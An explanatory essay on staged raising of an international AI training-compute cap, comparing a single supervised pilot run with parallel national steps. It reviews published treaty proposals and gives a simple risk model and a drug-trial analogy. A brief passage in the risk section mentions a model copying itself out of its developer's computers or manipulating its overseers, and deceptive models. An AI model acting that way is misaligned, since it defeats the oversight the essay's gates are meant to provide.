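# Single supervised pilot runs or parallel national steps in staged AI scaling

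## What is a compute step, and who could take it first?

A compute step is an agreed rise in the amount of computing power that developers may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. States would take such steps after they had agreed on a cap, the largest amount anyone may use, and wanted to raise it one level at a time. No such cap is in force today. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order that President Trump has revoked, but these only trigger duties such as reporting and evaluation. Several published proposals do contain a cap, and an agreement whose cap can rise has to settle who goes first. One internationally supervised training run could reach the new level first, or all licensed developers could start on the same day.

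### Training runs and their size

A language model begins as a long list of numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) compares them to trillions of knobs. In training, the model receives part of a sentence and guesses the next word, and a calculation then adjusts each parameter slightly so that the guess would have been better. Each adjustment takes a few additions and multiplications, but the total is enormous because there are trillions of parameters and the procedure repeats over trillions of words. This phase is called pre-training. Further rounds, called post-training, then shape how the model behaves and improve its programming and mathematics. A training run is the whole process from random numbers to a finished model.

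Each of those additions and multiplications is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating-point numbers are the form in which computers store fractions and decimals). The number of FLOP in a run is the usual measure of its size. Speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second. If the total is like the distance a car has travelled, a comparison that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses, then FLOP per second is like the reading on the speedometer. The totals are so large that people write them in shorthand, with 1e27 standing for a one followed by 27 zeros. For a sense of the lower end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week for 1e22 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2.1e25, according to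 Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*

The latest published estimate for the largest training run is just under 1e27 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale printed it on 30 October 2026, and the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the same figure from a New York Times article of 15 October. The estimate comes from outsiders because the large AI companies give no details of their training. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, at about 5e26 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 1.3e27 FLOP, but this is little more than an informed guess. So outsiders know the size of the largest run only to within a factor of two or three.

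Runs of this size are physically hard to overlook. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion to operate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced ones) has grown fivefold per year, doubling every 5.2 months.

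What counts toward the total is less settled than the unit, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training. The EU AI Act counts all compute meant to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The difference may be tolerable for a reporting duty, but it matters more for a cap, because a limit on pre-training alone would encourage developers to move computing into post-training.

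### Why cap compute, and what a cap leaves free

A model's danger depends on what it can do, and its compute, the number of operations used to train it, is only a rough guide to that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges this and prefers limits on capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. Compute is also a number rather than a judgement, and training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies, because they cannot afford runs of that size.

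Compute is a useful measure because it is linked, though loosely, to ability. As compute, data and parameters grow, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Abilities improve less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2e22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until the answers are exactly right. This explanation may well be correct, but it does not help an overseer much, because an overseer often needs to know whether a model can give the correct answer or complete an attack. A new compute level can therefore bring abilities that nobody predicted from the level below, which is the reason to examine models at each level before going on to the next.

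Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the size of today's runs would not pause AI development, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer capped at 1e27 FLOP could, after about fourteen months, match what takes 3e27 FLOP with present methods, a threefold step with no change in the cap. The rate is uncertain and past gains may not continue, but there is little dispute that capability would keep rising under a fixed cap.

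GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training, which gave better returns at the time. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, so the comparison depends on what is counted. In late 2026 OpenAI published a series of measurements of perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and proposed it as a shared measure for pacing the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the series as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of the progress between them to post-training and to models that reason at length before they answer.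 The post also explains that perplexity could not simply replace compute in an agreement, because it measures only pre-training and scores vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into pieces.

A cap may therefore have to be lowered just to keep capability where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that new techniques will soon make any fixed threshold outdated. Raising the cap would thus add to progress already being made under the existing one.

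### Steps, gates and the order of runs

Finke describes how a cap would rise. Signatories agree on what he calls a relaxation condition, which might be the passing of a fixed period or the approval of a council of experts. The cap goes up once the condition holds, and the process repeats in gradual increases. A high enough cap would amount to the end of the agreement. Finke addresses when the cap should rise, but whatever the condition, there is also the question of who may train at the new level first.

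Who may train at a new compute level first depends on where the gate is placed. A gate is an examination that a model must pass before the next training runs may start. In a parallel step, all licensed developers (companies or state bodies with permission to train up to the cap) may use the new level from the same day. Their models then go through the gate together before training may start at the level above. With a pilot run, the gate comes within the step. A single run under international supervision reaches the new level, examiners study the result, and the other developers, called followers, may train at that level only if the model passes. The waiting period is the time between the start of the pilot run and the day the followers may start. Neither "pilot run" nor "parallel step" is an established term.

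A pilot run differs from an exclusive project in what the agreement promises everyone else. Once the pilot has passed, its followers have a right to train at the new level. In an exclusive project, only a single body may ever train above some threshold, even if its results are good. The two are easy to confuse because both start with one supervised run above the old cap while everyone else stays below it.

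### Five developers and one step

In an invented example, the cap is 1e27 FLOP, counting pre-training and post-training together, and the next level is 3e27. Five licensed developers operate in three states, with three in the first state and one in each of the other two. Training at the new level takes four months, and the examination takes two. The pilot is an additional run, and all five developers follow it.

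| | Parallel step | Pilot run first |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 4 | All five developers train | The pilot trains |
| Months 4 to 6 | Examination of five models | Examination of the pilot's model |
| Month 6 | All five cleared | Pilot cleared, followers may start |
| Months 6 to 10 | | All five followers train |
| Months 10 to 12 | | Examination of five models |
| Month 12 | | All five followers cleared |
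| Runs at the new level | 5 | 6 |
| Compute for these runs | 1.5e28 FLOP | 1.8e28 FLOP |

The followers wait six months, so their models are cleared six months later than in a parallel step. The first model at the new level is cleared in month 6 under both arrangements. The pilot adds a fifth to the computing bill. The timetable assumes that every model passes. If the pilot fails, the followers do not start in month 6 and stay at 1e27 until a repaired or repeated pilot passes.

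The example's cap of 1e27 FLOP is close to the newest estimate for Astra. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a set level, ranging from 1e24 to 1e27, so the example is at the permissive end. Four months of training is about what Astra took. If the published estimates for Astra are right, a run of 3e27 FLOP in 120 days would need 225,000 to 300,000 chips of the same kind, fewer than the 400,000 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects for OpenAI's next model. Better chips also reduce the number needed. When the older H100 was the standard chip, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* thought that even 1e27 would take at least 200,000. The two months of examination are an assumption, with no comparable figure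 to base them on.

The size of the step is also a choice. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI reports, runs triple in size in a little over eight months. Parallel steps that each triple the cap, taken every six months without a pause, would raise it ninefold in a year, which is faster than runs have grown without a cap. Steps with a pilot would triple the cap in a year if the next pilot waits until the followers have finished. An agreement meant to slow growth through parallel steps would therefore need smaller steps or longer pauses between them.

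There are also intermediate arrangements. One of the five developers could run the pilot under supervision, which would bring the number of runs back to five but give that developer, and its state, the first model. The followers could start when the pilot's training ends, in month 4, and stop if the examination finds a serious problem. Or two pilots using different methods could go first, and three developers could follow.

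The choice among these arrangements involves safety, the race between developers and between states, how much power is concentrated in whoever holds the first model, fairness among states, and the work of verification. For safety, it matters whether a danger is a shared hazard or a run-specific one. A shared hazard would be present in every run at the new level, whoever conducts it, while a run-specific hazard comes from one developer's data, methods or mistakes.

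## What have existing proposals said about who goes first?

Most published plans for limiting AI development would let one body train the largest models, and they give much less detail about anyone else. The plans differ in how many runs would reach a new level first, who would control those runs, what other states and companies would receive, and whether they could ever train at that level themselves. The plans are vaguest on this last point, the right to follow.

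### One body and no followers

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving a single, highly secure facility the exclusive right to train models above a set amount of compute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Signatory states would require cloud-computing companies to prevent larger runs anywhere else. The suggested threshold is 1e24 FLOP. GPT-4 had already used about twenty times that much, and the latest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly a thousand times the threshold, so only the consortium could have trained frontier models from the start.

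Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the largest existing ones and try to make that level provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Only the consortium could advance to the next level this way. For everyone else, the threshold would fall over time to offset better algorithms. Each success would therefore widen the gap between the consortium and outside developers.

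Hausenloy and colleagues expect member states to receive scientific discoveries at first, such as medical advances from specialised systems, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another member. General-purpose systems would come later, with some mechanism for sharing the economic gains. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with signatories. If its researchers learned to get the same ability out of a smaller model, outsiders could apply that technique to the largest models and make them much more capable. A pilot run would face the same difficulty, because some of what followers need to learn to avoid the pilot's mistakes would also make their models stronger.

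The consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would belong to its member states, with broad membership in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, because varied approaches would probably speed up safety research. Several runs could then reach a new level together, but all would still belong to the consortium.

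*Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, again makes MAGIC the world's only AGI project and relies on a global compute cap to keep it out of a race. Miotti and Wasil also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Under their draft, an international agency would do research on highly powerful systems, and it could lift the moratorium threshold if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

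This clause is about as close as the early proposals come to letting one body go first and others follow. But its test is much harder to meet than a pilot's, because the evidence would have to cover superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while a pilot only has to show that the next compute level is acceptable. The draft is also unclear on whether the agency itself may train above the threshold, and it gives no developer a right to start afterwards.

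Some plans also put a ceiling on the body that has exclusive rights to build the larger models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in proposals published since 2023. In Tolga Bilge's proposal, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory alone would develop models above 1e23 FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could go beyond 2.5e25 FLOP, which is slightly above the estimate for GPT-4. The laboratory would also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

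*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, sets thresholds by risk. It proposes an international joint laboratory for models whose risk is above a "tolerable" level. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop a model until adequate means of safety and control were available. Risk thresholds would not become outdated as compute thresholds do, but somebody would have to judge a model's risk before the model exists.

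The convention's definitions also seem to give other developers a way to follow the laboratory. If the laboratory's work showed that some type of model carried only a tolerable risk, that type would fall below the line, and other developers could build it. Scholefield and colleagues don't mention this route in their comparison. The convention names the distribution of AI's global benefits as one of its main objectives, but a state can receive benefits from the laboratory without ever being allowed to repeat its runs.

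### One partnership first

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to proposing a sequence. The last of the four institutions in his paper is a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. The partners would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a computing cluster with them and train one frontier model as a "pilot" project. If they considered it a success, they would buy the following generation of chips and train a larger model, deciding every one to two years whether to continue. Eventually the partnership would be the first to conduct most frontier training runs.

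The pilot in this plan mainly tests the partnership. Its primary goal is to show that the project is feasible and to produce a frontier model, although Belfield also wants it to set an example by including risk assessments and evaluations before, during and after training. If the pilot succeeds, the partnership could move to the next level, but the outcome wouldn't affect whether anyone else is permitted to do so.

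Under Belfield's proposal, other developers would fall behind the partnership because of the supply of chips, without a ban on private companies doing frontier training. The makers of the most advanced chips would sell them to the partnership first, and at some point perhaps to nobody else for a specified period. Companies could join the partnership, build on its models, or train smaller ones of their own. Once the partnership moved to newer chips, it could sell the old ones to licensed companies or public bodies in the participating states.

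A licensee that bought enough of these chips could presumably repeat a run of the size the partnership had completed one generation earlier. Belfield does not present this as a rule, but the effect would resemble a waiting period of one to two years, compared with six months in the example of the five developers. However, no examination would be required before the sale, so the licensee could start when the chips arrived, whatever the partnership had learned about its own model. If the partnership kept its old chips, the licensee might never start.

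Licensees would certainly receive a finished product. They could use the partnership's model over the internet or, with sufficient security, hold a copy and adapt it for particular purposes. Belfield compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. He expects the US government to be the main decision-maker and to notify or consult its allies. He also compares the arrangement with the F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partner countries differ in what they pay and how early they get access.

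China would stay outside Belfield's plan, because he regards the risk of espionage and theft as unacceptably high. It might receive redacted test results and some assurance that there were no secret training runs. So the order of runs is partly meant to preserve a lead over China. In an agreement that China had signed, the same order would need a different justification, and the Chinese developers would have to be among the followers.

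### A threshold that rises for everyone

The alternative is to raise the limit for everyone at once. A forum post that Hausenloy and colleagues cite takes this idea furthest. It proposes two thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors must watch a run and may pause it, and above the upper one, runs are forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day on an explicit schedule, so that capabilities don't jump suddenly when a pause ends. If someone finds a more efficient way to train, a neutral international board of experts can vote to lower the thresholds quickly.

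If the schedule tripled the limit in a year, the daily rise would be about 0.3 per cent. Steps this small leave no distinct level for a pilot to reach before other developers. A supervised project could still train some months ahead of the schedule. With a six-month lead, it would be working at about 1.7 times the general limit, and a bad result would be a reason to halt the daily rise. The post does not propose this, but it includes an exception that a pilot could use. A run above the upper threshold may go ahead if a supermajority of the expert board finds its safety case convincing and the representatives of all the parties agree. The success of such a run would not change the limit for other developers, which rises on a fixed schedule.

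The post's way of counting compute would also limit what followers could do with copies of a pilot's model. It counts every operation in a model's history back to September 2021, including those used to make its base model and any training data produced by other models. A developer who adapted a copy of the pilot's model would therefore have to count all the compute behind that model. Followers who received copies during the waiting period could run them but would break the cap as soon as they trained them further.

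Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that also treats all developers alike. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could pause a single company after a bad audit, but nothing in the recommendation requires one company's audit to finish before another company starts training.

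Finke models gradual increases that would come less often than daily, and he points out that fixed dates have a weakness, because developers who feel sure that a limit will end on a certain day can spend the preceding months preparing for a bigger effort. In a parallel step with an announced date, all licensed developers would have the same reason to prepare, and their runs would probably start close together. A daily rise avoids this because no single day's increase would be worth waiting for.

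### What has to happen before the limit rises

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid training above 1e24 FLOP, possibly for decades. It leaves the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate and offers four candidates. The first is a strong field of alignment research that has solved the problems it takes on over several years. The second is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. The third is strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and the fourth is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentrated power or international stability.

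Such a project could carry out a pilot run, but Scher and colleagues do not say what it would do once the restrictions ended. It might train first, train alone, or work alongside many private developers. The agreement's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, would probably decide. Article I of the draft reserves activities that need international supervision for states that have joined. On the same principle, whoever ran the pilot, and everyone who followed, would have to be inside the agreement.

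Finke describes the project as one of the earlier draft's necessary conditions for relaxing the limits. This is too strong, because Scher and colleagues write only that the conditions "may include" it. He also assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so the relaxation would benefit nobody else.

He rates seven kinds of condition on four criteria. Accuracy, which he considers the most important, is how well a condition captures whether the risks have really been dealt with. The other three are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, how easily everyone can verify that it has been met, and whether earlier treaties set a successful precedent. Four of the seven could serve as a signal to raise a cap.

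| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |

The global project gets a medium mark for accuracy because creating it reduces the risks only indirectly. A unified project could devote more effort to safety than competing companies can, but it would still have to work out when further development was acceptable. It scores low on sovereignty because it could become powerful relative to any single state. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could also keep the restrictions in force by refusing. The project scores low on precedent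 because states may never have coordinated to this extent. Finke gives no separate reason for the high mark on verifiability, but governments can easily tell whether a project exists.

In these ratings, an absence of incidents does at least as well as a global project on every criterion and better on sovereignty. But Finke doubts that a period without incidents under restrictions shows that development without them would be safe, and he notes that someone could stage incidents to keep the restrictions in place. The ratings are one author's rough judgements and cannot settle the choice between conditions. His reasons are more useful, especially that founding a project does not show that the next level is safe. A pilot run would at least produce a model from that level to examine, so it should do better on accuracy. It would probably do somewhat worse on verifiability, since states can disagree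 more easily about the result of an examination than about whether an organisation exists.

Finke also sketches conditions that depend on a model passing a test. Developers might have to build a system above a given capability level that produces no harmful output when skilled testers attack it. His example shows how misleading a test result can be. In about 3,000 hours of work, no tester broke one such system on all ten test cases, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The condition also differs from a pilot because the cap would still apply. Developers would have to build the demonstration system below the cap, so the evidence would come from the old level.

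### Where the order of runs stays open

We can now compare the proposals by who would train at a new level and what would happen to everyone else.

| Proposal | Who may train at a new level | May others train there later? |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium | No |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | The laboratory, up to 2.5e25 FLOP | No |
| Joint laboratory with risk levels | The laboratory, up to "unacceptable" risk | Only if the risk proves "tolerable" |
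| Moratorium treaty of 2023 | Open, once the agency lifts the threshold | Open |
| US-led partnership | The partnership first, in most cases | Open; old chips may go to licensed bodies |
| Thresholds that rise daily | Any developer, under inspection | Yes, from the same day |
| Audits above a threshold | Any developer that satisfies the auditors | Yes, without waiting |
| Gradual increases of a limit | Open | Open |
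| Global project as a condition (Finke's reading) | The project | No |
| Ban until exit conditions hold | Open | Open |

No proposal in the table contains the full rule for a pilot run, but some contain parts of it. MAGIC has a gate between levels, the US-led partnership has an order of runs, and the moratorium treaty would allow the limit to be lifted for others based on an agency's findings. The seven conditions in Finke's analysis of July 2026 do not include a successful supervised run at the next level. Claims about how followers would behave or how long they should wait therefore have to rest on reasoning and comparisons with other fields.

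One reason may be that older treaties offer little to copy. Finke reviewed eight, on subjects from warships and nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the restrictions can end. They mainly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

Withdrawal rules also affect a pilot. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice, a period he bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The followers in the five-developer example wait six months, so a state that gave notice on the day the pilot began could leave the agreement two months before the followers were allowed to start. Negotiators who wanted a pilot would need a shorter waiting period, a longer notice period, or an explicit statement that a pilot run does not count as an extraordinary event.

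Finke's recommended agreement would last five years. An organisation founded at the start would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the parties' approval. These conditions could include the order of runs. If the parties had not agreed by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Termination would remove the cap for every developer on the same day, so postponing the decision about who goes first may lead to a parallel start with no further gates.

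## When does sending one run ahead lower the risk?

Sending one run ahead lowers the risk if all runs at the new level carry the same danger, some of them would survive it, and examiners would probably notice the danger in the first one. If any of these conditions fails, a pilot helps little and can even add risk, because it is usually an extra run. The idea goes back to a metaphor about an urn, and simple arithmetic shows how far the metaphor supports it.

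### Each run as a draw from an urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is an invention that greatly benefits people. A black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (Bostrom's 2019 paper, quoted in the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they luckily turned out to be hard to make.

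In the AI version of this argument, each training run is a draw. Some models will pursue the goals their developers intended and others won't, and developers cannot be sure which kind they have until after training. If each draw had a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in five draws would be almost 23 per cent. Competition may make each draw more dangerous, but the number of draws matters even if developers are careful and trust one another.

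For a pilot run to lower the risk, a bad model must also do more harm than a good one can repair. People who make this argument usually believe that attack is easier than defence. Humans are easy to kill and to threaten, and an engineered pandemic is probably easier to start than to stop, so a well-behaved model that arrives three months before a dangerous one might not help much. Others reply that one good project could improve everyone's prospects, for instance by finding and sharing a reliable alignment method, and that more projects mean more attempts. Much of this disagreement is about how capable the models are, since a more capable bad model can do more damage. The reply is weaker against a pilot run than against an exclusive project, because the followers still get their own attempts later.

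However, each ball in Bostrom's metaphor is a technology, so five laboratories that invent the same thing have drawn one ball. If a compute level is dangerous in itself, five runs at that level may also amount to drawing the same ball five times. The benefit of sending one run first depends on how much the runs have in common.

### A small model of a shared hazard

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there are N developers and a shared hazard exists at the new level with probability q. If the hazard exists, each run causes a disaster with probability h, independently of the other runs. A run that causes no disaster reveals the hazard with probability d, and all later runs then stop. A disaster here is so bad that it makes no difference whether one run causes it or several do.

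In a parallel step, all N runs go ahead before anyone has learned anything. Each run avoids disaster with probability 1 − h, and all of them do so with probability (1 − h)^N. The risk of the whole step is therefore:

q[1 − (1 − h)^N]

With a pilot, disaster can come about in two ways. The pilot may cause it, with probability h. Or the pilot gets through (1 − h), the examiners miss the hazard (1 − d), and at least one of the N followers causes the disaster. Together this gives:

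q[h + (1 − h)(1 − d)(1 − (1 − h)^N)]

For the five developers in the earlier example, let q be 0.1, h 0.2 and d 0.7. The risk of the parallel step is then 6.7 per cent. If a pilot runs first and all five developers follow, the risk is 3.6 per cent, even though there are six runs instead of five. The pilot accounts for 2.0 percentage points of this, and the other 1.6 come from the followers training after a hazard has gone unnoticed.

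Both formulas are proportional to q. If the hazard were a hundred times less likely, both risks would be a hundred times smaller, and the pilot would still remove 46 per cent of the risk. The likelihood of a hazard therefore matters a great deal to whether states should raise the cap, but in this model it doesn't affect who should go first. Few governments would knowingly accept a 3.6 per cent chance of an irreparable disaster, and the values are large only to make the differences easy to see.

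The model covers only disasters that happen before the gate, during training or testing. If a danger appears only after release, a parallel step has an advantage, because examiners can look at five AI models before anyone releases one. If each examination independently had a 70 per cent chance of finding the problem, all five would miss it about once in 400 cases. A pilot's model released in month 6 would have had one examination, with a 30 per cent chance of a miss. So an agreement with a pilot should probably keep the pilot's model out of general use until examiners have seen some of the followers' models too.

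A gate at the end of a run comes too late to prevent some serious dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of the developer's computers or manipulate its overseers before its training is complete. Someone could also steal or misuse a model that the developer has only deployed internally.

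### Where the advantage disappears

If h is 1, the hazard strikes every time it exists, so a parallel step and a pilot carry the same risk, 10 per cent in the example. A pilot would reveal the hazard first, but nobody could use the lesson. The advantage of a pilot shrinks gradually as h approaches 1. At h = 0.5 the pilot removes a third of the risk, and at h = 0.8 about a seventh.

If d is 0, examiners never notice anything, and the pilot is simply a sixth run. It raises the risk from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent. The two arrangements break even where

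d = h(1 − h)^(N − 1) / [1 − (1 − h)^N]

which is about 0.12 in the example. Examiners who found one shared hazard in eight would thus be just good enough to justify the extra run on safety grounds. If one of the five developers conducted the pilot in place of its own later run, the pilot could not do worse than a parallel step in this model.

The break-even point also depends on the number of developers. With two developers, the parallel step carries a risk of 3.6 per cent and the pilot arrangement 2.9 per cent. The examiners must then find at least 44 per cent of hazards for the extra run to be worthwhile. With ten developers, the risks are 8.9 and 4.1 per cent. A pilot is therefore most useful when many developers are waiting to train. If only two companies are at the frontier, it may be simpler to let one of them go first.

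All of this assumes that a discovery stops every later run. In practice, d is the chance that examiners find the hazard multiplied by the chance that everybody acts on the finding. If examiners find it 70 per cent of the time but the followers act on the finding in only half of those cases, the effective d is 0.35 and the risk rises to 5.5 per cent. Evidence that a model is deceptive, for instance, may well be ambiguous, and followers with expensive chips idle would have a motive to interpret it favourably.

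### Six volunteers in one morning

Drug trials also involve a choice between treating one person first and treating everyone at once. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The infusions began at 8 a.m. and followed one another at ten-minute intervals, according to *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006), by Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who later treated the men. Severe headaches set in after a median of one hour. The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), which is about when the first could have been expected to fall ill. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically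 ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, two after prolonged organ support.

The trial did have a gate. The plan was to test four doses, from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram, on four groups of eight. After each group, the investigators were to wait at least 14 days and get a safety board's approval before giving anyone the next dose. A parallel step works the same way, with everybody starting together at each level and an examination before the next. The gate didn't help because the harm came at the lowest dose.

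The organisers had considered the danger. An immunologist's statement for the ethics committee mentioned the kind of reaction that occurred and rated the risk as low. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that the method of calculating the starting dose from animal studies "proved dangerously wrong". In the model's terms, the organisers had underestimated q. The advantage of going one at a time does not depend on q, so dosing one man first would still have protected the others.

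The Royal Statistical Society concluded that testing the drug's safety had not required treating six men at once. Apart from speed, cost and convenience, the only advantage it saw was less variable measurements of how the drug moves through the body. It recommended that trials leave a "proper interval" between subjects, long enough for problems to emerge, and justify that interval in their protocols. Treating six pairs of subjects, with one in each pair on the drug and one on a placebo, would require five such intervals. The society allowed an exception if the sponsor could show that the risk was low enough for simultaneous treatment. A compute agreement could make a similar exception, allowing parallel steps when the rise in compute is small.

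A separate group of experts led by Gordon Duff recommended that trials of this type give the first dose to only one person and wait long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on reducing risks in first human trials in 2007. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Researchers had tested other drugs of the same class in humans before the Rennes trial, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records, but that experience did not protect the volunteers.

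An interval helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to learn something. The men in London received their infusions one after another, but the ten-minute intervals were too short. Blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions went to a private laboratory elsewhere, and the results were not available while the men's condition was getting worse. The Royal Statistical Society therefore wanted protocols to state when results would arrive, as well as when staff would take the samples. If the five AI developers started their runs one month apart, the fifth would begin in month 4, when the first had just finished training and nobody had examined its model yet.

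The comparison fails in one important respect, because an injured volunteer does not injure the others. All six men who received the drug became ill, so h was close to 1, the value at which a pilot is useless against a disaster that affects everyone. Yet giving the drug to one man first would have left one man ill instead of six. For accidents that stay contained and alert everyone else, the relevant measure is the number of accidents. With the values used above, the expected number is 0.10 in a parallel step and 0.044 with a pilot. If h is 1, it is 0.5 in a parallel step and 0.1 with a pilot. A pilot is therefore most valuable against accidents that are frequent but contained, and least valuable against those that nobody can contain.

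Soon after the trial, Houlton (2006) observed in *Global Report* that staggering doses also raises the ethical problem of who should go first. In a drug trial that person has volunteered, but an AI accident might harm people in states that had no say in the pilot.

### Two pilots, and starts that overlap

The table applies the same model to other orders of runs. It keeps q at 0.1, h at 0.2 and d at 0.7, and assumes four months of training and two of examination, as in the earlier timetable.

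| Arrangement | Runs | Last model cleared in month | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers at once | 5 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Pilot first, followers start in month 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.6% to 6.0% |
| Two pilots at once, then all five | 7 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Pilot first, then all five | 6 | 12 | 3.6% |
| One of the five first, then the other four | 5 | 12 | 3.4% |
| One, then another, then the other three | 5 | 18 | 2.8% |
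| The five one after another | 5 | 30 | 2.6% |
| One run and no followers | 1 | 6 | 2.0% |

Two simultaneous pilots give examiners two chances to find the hazard, so they miss it 9 per cent of the time instead of 30. But the chance that a pilot triggers the disaster rises from 20 to 36 per cent, which outweighs the benefit of the better information. If d is about 0.4, though, the risk is slightly lower with two pilots, at 5.1 per cent against 5.2. The second pilot therefore makes almost no difference on shared hazards. A better reason to run one would be to try a different training method.

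Overlapping starts save two months, but the followers are already halfway through their runs when the examiners report in month 6. If the danger is spread evenly over training, much of the harm may already have happened, and the risk is 6.0 per cent, not far below that of a parallel step. If the danger comes only near the end, when the model is most capable, the followers stop in time and the risk stays at 3.6 per cent. The second case seems more likely for a model that has to be clever to do damage. A safer compromise would be to let followers start early but hold them at the old compute level until the pilot's results arrive.

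Training one at a time carries the lowest risk of any arrangement that lets all five developers train, but most of the improvement comes from the first two places in the queue. Going from three stages to five reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points and takes another year.

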